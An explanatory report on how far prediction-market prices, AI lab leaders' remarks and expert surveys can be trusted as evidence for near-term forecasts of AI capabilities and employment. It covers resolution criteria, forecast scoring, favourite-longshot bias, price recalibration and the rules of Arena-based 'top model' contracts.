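# How reliable prediction markets and AI lab leaders' statements are as evidence for near-term forecasts of AI capabilities and jobs

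## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Short-horizon AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and how they will affect employment, from a few days to about two years ahead. Most of these estimates are based on prediction market prices, public remarks by lab leaders, or surveys of experts. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A lab leader is a chief executive or other senior head of a company that develops leading AI models.

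The case for prediction markets draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people. In 2007, a group including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Asterisk (2026) recounts this history in a sceptical review of the markets' record, written by someone who runs a company that sells AI forecasts.

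### One question in three forms

Traders, executives and survey panels have all forecast when AI will do the hardest intellectual work that people do, but each group has answered a slightly different question.

Traders on the exchange Kalshi bet on when the next Millennium Prize will be awarded. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous mathematics problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In June 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 3% chance of another award before 2027 and a 38% chance before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, which displays those prices. People commonly read a price of 38 cents for a contract that pays $1 as a 38% chance, though biases in prices can make that reading inaccurate. The forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, but it doesn't require AI to be involved,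 so the contract would also pay out if the prize went to a person who worked without AI.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that there was "a very good chance" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving "within the next 5 years", according to a transcript on Versolexis. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His forecast has a deadline, but it gives no numerical probability and no test for whether AGI has arrived by then.

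The survey version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040, as quoted in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The experts' central answer for 2040 was 60%, but their answers varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that one quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

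*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved one of the Millennium problems in November 2026, and how the community around the proof checker Lean verified the proof. This means LEAP's event happened about fourteen years before the 2040 date. Kalshi's event has not happened yet because the Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize. Only the institute can award it (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2018), and it is withholding the money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026).

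Other questions would also resolve differently depending on their wording. Polymarket, another exchange, ran a contract to the end of 2025 that would have paid if someone solved a problem, whether recognized by an award "or otherwise", according to the rules that Struct displays. There would now be a good case for paying out a contract with the same wording and a later deadline. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI system "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that a human helped to steer would probably not count. The median forecast from the 17 people who had answered was December 2035.

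These written rules, together with the named data source that decides the outcome, are the resolution criteria. Anyone quoting a forecast has to include them, and they are especially easy to omit when quoting survey figures. For example, Aigazine reported that LEAP's experts put 23% odds on rapid AI progress by 2030. The Institute had asked them what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, and it later reworded its own report to match the question.

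### From benchmark scores to jobs

Forecasts about AI cover several quantities, and one can change without the others. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. Scores therefore have a ceiling, and Sarma and colleagues observe that scores on leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of the benchmark's release. A model's release date depends as much on the company's decision as on what the model can do. A ranking is relative, so a model can take first place after a tiny improvement or lose it without getting worse. Kalshi settles its weekly contracts on the best AI using Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. Asterisk dismisses Arena as a measure because it counts votes instead of scoring performance on tasks.

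The time horizon is closer to a measure of work. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluation group METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours. A time horizon needs to be reported with its success rate, because a model's horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%. LEAP's panellists now forecast this measure too, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

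Company revenue shows what customers pay for AI, which is evidence of use but not of jobs lost. Employment forecasts usually target the official US unemployment rate, and small differences in wording can determine whether a contract pays. Kalshi's *Unemployment in January 2026?* (2026) offered contracts on a rate "above" each of several thresholds. The rate was 4.3%, so "above 4.2%" paid and "above 4.3%" did not. Polymarket's contracts for 2026 pay if the rate in any month is at or above the threshold, under the rule in Accrue's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026?*, so a rate of exactly 4.3% would pay at the 4.3% threshold. The "any month" clause also makes each contract a forecast of the year's peak rate, which is never lower than the December rate.

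A central estimate also differs from the probability of an extreme, so the following two forecasts could both be sound. The forecasters surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected unemployment of about 4.4% at the end of 2026. In June, Polymarket's contract on unemployment reaching 10% or more at some point in the year cost 6 cents, according to Accrue's *Will US unemployment reach at least 10.0% in 2026?*.

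Unemployment is also an imprecise measure of AI's effect on jobs. It counts only people who are looking for work, so it misses those who have given up, and it rises in any recession, whatever the cause. Hiring in exposed occupations, the ones whose tasks AI can most readily do, should react sooner. But researchers have to choose which occupations count as exposed, and their choice can change the result.

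Predicting any of these labour figures from a capability forecast requires further assumptions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can handle most customer-service calls by the end of next year, a 50% chance that firms deploy it widely if it can, and a 30% chance that they then cut staff instead of answering more calls. The chance of job cuts by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%.

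Historical precedents are little help with the middle term. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying US factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They also report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects beliefs about slow deployment, but some is surely due to how the questions were asked.

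Groups that expect fast progress in AI often expect modest change in employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances by 2030 but only small declines in labour force participation, in line with an ageing population. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, yet the median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total employment will be down by only 4% in 2035. Although the two questions may have drawn different forecasters and Metaculus' criteria for AGI are undemanding, a reader could not have inferred the employment forecast from the AGI date.

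### The platforms

Kalshi is a regulated US exchange where people trade with dollars. Polymarket is a similar market that uses blockchain-based contracts. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 435,672 markets settled there between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. Very little of this money concerns AI. Asterisk found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in volume, and put sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

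Manifold works like a market but uses play money, and its users write their own questions. In July 2025 its traders gave AI a 31% chance of solving a Millennium problem before 2030, according to Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*. Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters submit probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community prediction and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. A Metaculus figure is a summary of opinions, not a price, although news reports often confuse the two.

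### Calibration and the two scores

Forecasts are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether a source is well calibrated, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

To score individual forecasts, write *p* for the probability stated and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions,

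Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/*N*) Σ [*o* ln *p* + (1 − *o*) ln(1 − *p*)]

With these signs, lower is better for both. Under both, forecasters also score best on average by stating the probability they believe, rather than a more extreme or more cautious one. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

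The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window. If an event given that probability happens, the Brier penalty is 1.00, compared with 0.90 for a forecast of 5%. The logarithmic penalties are 7.6 and 3.0. The logarithmic score is more informative for rare, high-impact events, but it becomes infinite if a forecaster gives even one event a probability of zero and that event happens.

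A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same five questions, two of which turn out "yes". Ana gives the base rate, 40%, every time. Ben gives higher probabilities to the questions he thinks are more likely to turn out "yes".

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
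| A lab releases its next model this month | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| The top score on a benchmark passes 90% | Yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| A different company takes first place on Arena | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Unemployment rises by half a point | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The Clay Institute awards a prize | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.240** | | **0.122** |

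Ana gave each of the five events a 40% chance and two of them happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben's forecast on Arena was on the wrong side of 50%, and his forecasts average 46%, although only 40% of the events happened. His score is still half of hers, and lower is better. He also does better on the logarithmic score, with 0.40 to her 0.67.

The Murphy decomposition, a standard breakdown of the Brier score, shows why Ana's and Ben's scores differ. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and uncertainty depends only on the mix of outcomes. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24, and Ben's is 0.022 − 0.14 + 0.24. Ben's imperfect calibration worsens his score slightly, but his resolution improves it far more.

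### Baselines, shared questions and correlated outcomes

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, with no access to news or prices. On questions that settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Answering 50% every time scores a worse 0.25, but a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. The models' error was 11 to 15% lower than that of this stronger baseline. The baseline has an unfair advantage, because Li and colleagues computed the share from the outcomes themselves, and no forecaster knows it beforehand.

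The right baseline depends on the subject. Predicting "no change" is hard to beat for next month's unemployment rate, but far too easy to beat for a benchmark whose scores have risen all year. A forecaster of that benchmark should have to beat a prediction that the trend continues.

Forecasters also need to be compared on the same questions, because those who choose easier topics look more skilful. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a gap many times larger than any difference between the Claude models. A fair comparison averages the difference in squared error over the questions both forecasters answered. Asterisk could not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus this way because the platforms had too few questions in common. The evidence that one kind of platform is more accurate than another is therefore weak.

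AI questions are also a weak test of skill because their outcomes tend to be correlated. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He thought the jump was an overreaction, but the traders' reasoning is easy to see, since both outcomes depend on how good AI has become at mathematics. If the scores on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 therefore carry about as much information as three independent ones. A forecaster who expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast will score well on all twenty, possibly because of a single good guess.

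### Statements without a probability

This arithmetic can't be applied to a phrase like "a very good chance", but a reader can still use the likelihood ratio to judge how much such a remark should change a forecast. The ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the chance that a lab will release a model this month is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model's name then appears in the lab's public code. If a model's name appears there in 60% of the months with a release and 10% of the months without one, the ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, and the chance rises to 60%. A remark that a lab leader is equally likely to make whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

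## When can a market price be read as a probability?

Reading a 62-cent contract as a 62% chance assumes that the price matches traders' average belief and that this belief matches how often such events happen. Economic theory mostly addresses the first assumption, while studies of past trades test both together.

### From beliefs to a price

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price exactly equals the average belief. In their simplest model, a trader with wealth *y* thinks the event has probability *q*, and the contract costs *π*. The trader also has logarithmic utility, a standard way to describe caution about risk, in which halving one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Such a trader buys

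*x* = *y*(*q* − *π*) / (*π*(1 − *π*))

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. Suppose three traders have $100 each and put the chance at 40%, 60% and 80%. At a price of 60 cents, the pessimist sells 83 contracts, the optimist buys 83 and the third trader stays out. At 50 cents, the two higher bidders would want far more contracts than the pessimist would sell, so the price would rise. It settles at 60 cents, the average of the three beliefs.

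If the optimist has $300 instead of $100, the price becomes 68 cents, because the market averages beliefs in proportion to the money behind them. This weighting could improve the forecast if accurate traders tend to get richer, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out, but it could worsen the forecast if the wealthy traders made their money some other way.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) proved that the price can differ from traders' average belief. In his model, traders are indifferent to risk, and each spends a fixed budget entirely on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of 75 cents, $75 is spent on "yes" for every $25 spent on "no". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders must therefore think the chance is above 75%, but the price doesn't show how far above. The average belief is about 56% if those traders are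 barely above 75% and everyone else is near zero, and about 94% if they are certain and everyone else is just below 75%. In general, if the price is *π* dollars, the average belief can lie anywhere between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². For the 38-cent contract on a Millennium Prize before 2030, that range is 14% to 62%.

Manski thought his assumptions might be a best case for interpreting prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that those assumptions were the worst case, because few people bet everything they have when their estimate differs from the price by only one point. They simulated traders with various attitudes to risk whose beliefs spanned 10 percentage points, and the price was usually within a point of the average belief. They also found that prices near 50 cents were the most reliable, whereas Manski's range of average beliefs consistent with a price is widest there. The results differ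 because Manski's range allows for a crowd split between traders who think the event nearly certain and traders who think it nearly impossible, while the simulations used beliefs clustered around a centre.

The available evidence on people's actual beliefs supports Wolfers and Zitzewitz. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Under every set of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, these figures implied an average belief of between 54% and 59% that Bush would win. They also used data from a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game gave probabilities for American football results. Real-money prices on the same games were close to the players' average.

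Beliefs about AI may vary more than beliefs about football. LEAP's experts, for example, disagreed widely about the chance that AI will help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The gap between price and average belief grows with such disagreement, so the simulations that found a small gap apply less well to long-range AI questions than to questions about next month's model release.

A market price can be wrong even if it perfectly averages traders' beliefs. Individual errors cancel out if traders have independent information, but an error they all share stays in the price.

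### Money tied up until settlement

A contract that pays $1 in a year is worth less than $1 today, even if the event is certain. Suppose the event has a 95% chance and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. The contract is then worth 0.95 / 1.05, or 90.5 cents, and someone who reads the price as a probability will underestimate the chance by 4.5 points. If the payout is two years away, the contract is worth 86 cents.

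The wait for a payout can't lower both the "yes" and "no" prices. According to Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens*, the exchange locks up exactly $1 behind each pair of contracts, so the two prices have to add up to about $1. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within a year, and "yes" is overpriced at 9 cents. To profit from the mistake, a trader has to buy "no" for 91 cents and wait a year for an expected 95 cents. That return of 4.4% is less than the 5% they could earn elsewhere, so a well-informed trader won't correct the price. Buying "no" only becomes worthwhile when "yes" costs more than 9.5 cents. By the same arithmetic, the price of a 95% event can sit anywhere from 90.5 to 95.2 cents. Waiting therefore tends to leave long-dated prices too close to 50 cents, and a small chance can look almost twice as large as it is.

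*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes an earlier study by Page and Clemen that fits this account. Page and Clemen found that prices on the exchange InTrade well ahead of closing were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. They found no significant gap near closing, when traders had little time left to wait.

An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on open positions. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, though only to users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. If money earns 5% elsewhere, this interest raises the value of the 95% contract from 90.5 cents to about 94. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected events. In March 2026 it listed 13, all on elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. A long-dated AI contract on Polymarket would have earned no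 interest, so its price needs more correction than that of a similar contract on Kalshi.

### Hedging and manipulation

Some people might buy a contract as insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz rule this out by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract itself, but a jump in unemployment or a breakthrough in AI could affect their salaries and shares too. Suppose all traders have logarithmic utility and agree that an event has a 6% chance. If it would make each of them 20% poorer, the price would be 7.4 cents, because a dollar is worth more to them when they are poorer. If it would make them 20% richer, the price would be 5.1 cents. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because Bürgi and colleagues found that the median transaction on Kalshi was $35, which wouldn't insure much of a salary.

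Someone might also trade to move the price, perhaps to make a company look as if it is ahead. In the model with logarithmic utility, a manipulator is equivalent to a trader with a false belief. If honest traders have $9,000 and an average belief of 50%, a manipulator with $1,000 who trades as if the chance were 90% moves the price to 54 cents. If the true chance is 50%, the manipulator's expected loss is about $58. If the honest traders had only $1,000 between them, the same manipulator could move the price to 70 cents, at an expected loss of about $190.

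Those losses are profits for whoever trades against the manipulator. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in a 2009 theoretical paper that manipulation can make prices more accurate, because the prospect of these profits gives other traders a reason to become better informed. This argument works best when informed traders have enough money and time to respond. But many contracts are small. In the Kalshi data, traders had staked less than $9,000 in total on the median contract by the time it closed. A sudden move in a market of that size is weak evidence until other traders have had a chance to reverse it.

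### Fees and spreads

A market often has several prices that could be read as a probability. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce Kalshi's screen for a contract on US inflation in April 2025, six days before the official figure came out. Buying "yes" cost 32 cents, but selling it brought only 28 cents. The midpoint was 30 cents, and Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents, so a reported rise from 28% to 32% could have come from one small purchase, without any new information.

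Fees also discourage traders from correcting small errors. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged takers, the traders who accept an existing offer, 0.07 × *p*(1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars. It didn't charge makers, the traders who post offers, until after April 2025. At 50 cents the taker's fee was 1.75 cents, so a taker who believed the true chance was 51% had no reason to buy. Polymarket uses the same formula and charges only takers. Its rate for the Tech category is 0.05, so the fee there is at most 1.25 cents per contract.

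How a market charges fees also affects whether its price can be read as a probability. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability when there are no fees. The two remain equal if the fee is the same amount on both sides of a contract, but generally not if the fee is charged on winnings.

Together, the spread and the fee mean that a move of one or two cents in a quiet market shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

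### Longshots and favourites

Bettors have overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones since at least the 1940s, when researchers first documented the pattern at racetracks. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. It can arise from the cost of waiting for a payout, a taste for large payouts, or a tendency to overestimate small chances.

Kalshi's prices had a large bias, with cheap contracts paying out much less often than their prices implied. Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prices for 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025, all from the last ten days before closing. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. Takers, who accept existing offers, lost 31% on the average contract, and makers, who post those offers, lost 10%, but the bias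 appeared in both groups. A model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances reproduced the pattern.

A market price can be close to the true probability even when buyers lose heavily. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is only two percentage points too high. That error is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether an event is likely, but it matters a great deal to someone comparing a 5% risk of catastrophe with a 3% one.

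In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) looked for the same bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it to settlement. The average return on longshots (purchases below 10 cents) depended on how they averaged the trades.

| What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents | 95% interval |
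|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

The average longshot contract lost money, but longshots made a profit when returns were averaged by event. An event is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election or one for each company that might have the top-ranked AI model. The two averages differ because events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, and those events dominate the average when each contract counts separately. Longshot returns were even worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money.

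The contracts in the first row lost money even though they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because overpricing at 1 or 2 cents causes a large percentage loss, which can outweigh the gain from underpricing of the same size at 8 or 9 cents. On this measure, Polymarket's longshot prices were close to right as probabilities.

AI contracts would mostly fall in the Tech category, which also includes much besides AI and accounted for only 1.1% of the money spent. Tech purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% when each contract is weighted equally, with an interval of 5.6% to 35.7%. When all the money is pooled, they lost 18.9%, but the interval runs from a 42.3% loss to a 4.5% gain. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8% by either method. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't give category results with each event weighted equally, the calculation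 that reversed their overall finding.

These results suggest different corrections for the two exchanges. The true chance for a 6-cent contract is about 4.8% if buyers lose 20% on average, and about 2.4% if they lose 60%, as on Kalshi. For AI contracts on Polymarket, the Tech figure is more relevant, and correcting for it changes the probability implied by a 6-cent price by only about one percentage point.

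Polymarket data count against several simple explanations of the longshot bias. The tenth of traders who had favored longshots most in the past made 27% of longshot purchases in the following month, but they lost at almost the same rate as everyone else, so a few reckless gamblers can't account for the losses. Longshots also lost money in markets without fees, so fees can't be the whole explanation. Some Polymarket events let one dollar back a whole set of competing outcomes, which reduces the cash needed to bet against a longshot. If tied-up money were the main cause of the bias, longshots should have lost less in those events. With the money in each group pooled, they lost 26% there and 10% in other events. The two groups contain different events, so the comparison doesn't rule out tied-up money as a cause, but it is evidence against it as the whole explanation.

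### Recalibrating a price

If prices err in a regular way, a formula might correct them. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted one to 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025:

logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *p* is the price and *P* is the corrected probability. The intercept *a* measures a general lean towards "yes" or "no". When *a* is zero, a slope *b* above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

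On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.32, the correction raises the odds to the power 1.32. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, which become 3.06 after the correction, a probability of about 75%. A price of 10 cents becomes a probability of about 5%.

Le's study has no AI category, so this is only an illustration for AI. The study's six subjects differ widely, as the selected Kalshi slopes in the table show. The last column applies the longest-range slope to a 70-cent price, again with *a* = 0.

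| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month | 70 cents, over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 69% |

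A 70-cent AI contract with several months to run could therefore correspond to a probability of anywhere from 69% to 81%, if AI resembles one of these subjects. Le found that the pattern in five subjects predicted the slopes in the sixth poorly, which is a good reason not to treat the 1.32 average as a measurement for AI. Finance includes economic indicators, so its slopes are a more natural guide to contracts on unemployment.

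The slopes are also less precise than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades in one contract share a single outcome. Le estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is noise. The strongest finding, which holds on both exchanges, is that prices of political contracts are too close to 50 cents.

With trades sorted into ten price bands, the average gap between price and outcome was 11.7 percentage points in politics and between 0.7 and 2.2 points in the other five subjects. Politics still had the best Brier score, at 0.119, because its prices separated events that happened from those that didn't well enough to outweigh their poor calibration. The subjects involve different questions, so the scores don't show that political traders are more skilled.

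Le found a near-perfect slope for the last hour, while Bürgi and colleagues found 60% losses close to closing. Much of the difference probably comes from which prices they counted. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where a tiny error is a large share of the stake. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, two thirds of the prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more. Neither result supports applying Le's formula to a 2-cent contract.

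Recalibration can also fail within a single subject. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, fitted a more flexible correction to contracts on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, outcomes priced at 75 to 95 cents happened about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. But the correction did not improve overall scores by a statistically significant amount when they applied it to a later month.

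A correction that helps on average can make a forecast worse when the world changes abruptly. Asterisk describes a 2021 Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the contract cost 3 cents, and it later paid out. Le's average long-range slope would have lowered that 3% to 1%. A single AI model release can make several unlikely events happen together, so using the correction to widen the range of estimates would be safer than replacing the market's number with another.

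### Does more trading make a price more accurate?

People often cite the large sums of money traded as a reason to trust a market price. Asterisk tested this by classifying Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and measuring their accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. The sample had 6,797 contracts that the author judged potentially useful to decision-makers, of which 5,703 had settled. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy among contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship among shorter contracts.

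Asterisk suggests that popular topics may attract less-informed traders, with experts arriving later, or that a few people may account for much of the volume. The null result could also arise if heavily traded questions are harder. Still, other data are consistent with it. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume and found the favourite-longshot bias in all of them. The bias was worst in the least-traded group but didn't shrink steadily as volume rose. On Polymarket, longshot losses were largest in the markets with the most previous trading. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the outcomes than prices in single-contract trades.

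High trading volume, then, doesn't guarantee an accurate price for a contract on which AI model will lead a ranking this month. But it does make the price harder to manipulate and usually narrows the bid-ask spread, which are good reasons to prefer a busy market to one with a few hundred dollars in it.

Kalshi and Polymarket have not shown that they beat other ways of forecasting, according to Asterisk, despite their founders' claims about truth and accuracy. Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied a football contest that offers a small comparison between market prices and individual players. In 2003, two mock entrants copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money one. They finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000, so the prices beat nearly every individual player, but real money had no clear advantage over play money.

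## How informative are the markets on AI models and milestones?

The most heavily traded AI contracts are bets on which company or model will rank first in Arena's user votes. Others are bets on whether an Arena score will reach a threshold, when a company will release a model, or whether a company will announce that it has built AGI. Traders can price any of these accurately without revealing much about what AI can do, because each contract settles on something easier to check than capability.

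### What a "best AI model" contract measures

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* sets the rules for one such contract, which pays if a named large language model is ranked first by "Rank (UB)" on Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. Ties go to the model with the highest Arena Score, then to the one with more votes, and then to the one released earlier.

Rank (UB) allows for statistical error. Arena calculates it as one plus the number of models that score higher by more than the margin of error. No model scores higher than the top scorer, so the top scorer always has a rank of 1, and the first tie-break puts it ahead of any other model with that rank. In practice, the contract pays on the raw score, however small the lead.

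The lead can be tiny. In the week to November 15, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report that treats the two as tied. Arena uses the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of head-to-head votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes. If the scores had stayed the same until settlement, a contract on Carbon would have paid $1 and a contract on Argon nothing. The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind Carbon and would still have won about 44% of votes against it.

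Those votes record what users prefer, which can differ from what a model is able to do. Claude Opus 4.6 was still in the top eight that week, while the later Opus 4.8 was 27th. Rankings based on test problems can also differ from the vote. In August 2026, OpenAI had four of the six best coding scores on LiveBench, whose operators regularly rewrite the questions, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). But 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) reports that in October, Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of finishing the month on top of Arena's user vote.

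The result also depends on whether a contract uses Arena's style control, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting that can attract votes without making an answer more correct. Arena's default table includes this adjustment. Polymarket's main ranking contract for October 2025 used the unadjusted table, under the rule in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*. For December 2025, Polymarket also offered a version that used the adjusted table, shown in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules don't mention style control, but DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that both exchanges will use the unadjusted table for December 2026, not the one Arena shows by default.

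Kalshi's contracts are on individual models and Polymarket's are on companies, so they can't be compared directly. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi listed finished first, so all of its contracts for those months paid nothing. Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic paid in July and September, and its contract on Google paid in October. Scaling Kalshi's prices to add up to 100% would have left no probability for an unlisted model finishing first, which happened in all three months.

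Kalshi has also written rules for *TOPAI*, a contract on companies. It pays if a company's model ranks first on any day before a deadline, but a tie doesn't count. This is much harder than having the highest score, because Rank (UB) produces ties whenever scores are close. Read literally, the rule would have denied Google a win on a day when two of its own models, Carbon and Argon, tied for first.

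Timing can also decide the outcome. Arena adds a new model to the leaderboard only after the model has collected enough votes, so one released in the last days of a month may not be listed in time to win. The exchanges also check the leaderboard at different times, Kalshi at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon.

### Thresholds, release dates and AGI announcements

A threshold contract pays if a model's Arena score reaches a set level at any check before a deadline. Under Kalshi's *AISPIKE*, the checks are daily. Scores move as votes come in, so traders are forecasting the highest of many noisy readings. A rising top score means that users prefer the newest models to older ones by a wider margin, possibly because the answers are more pleasant to read, so the set level is not a fixed standard of ability.

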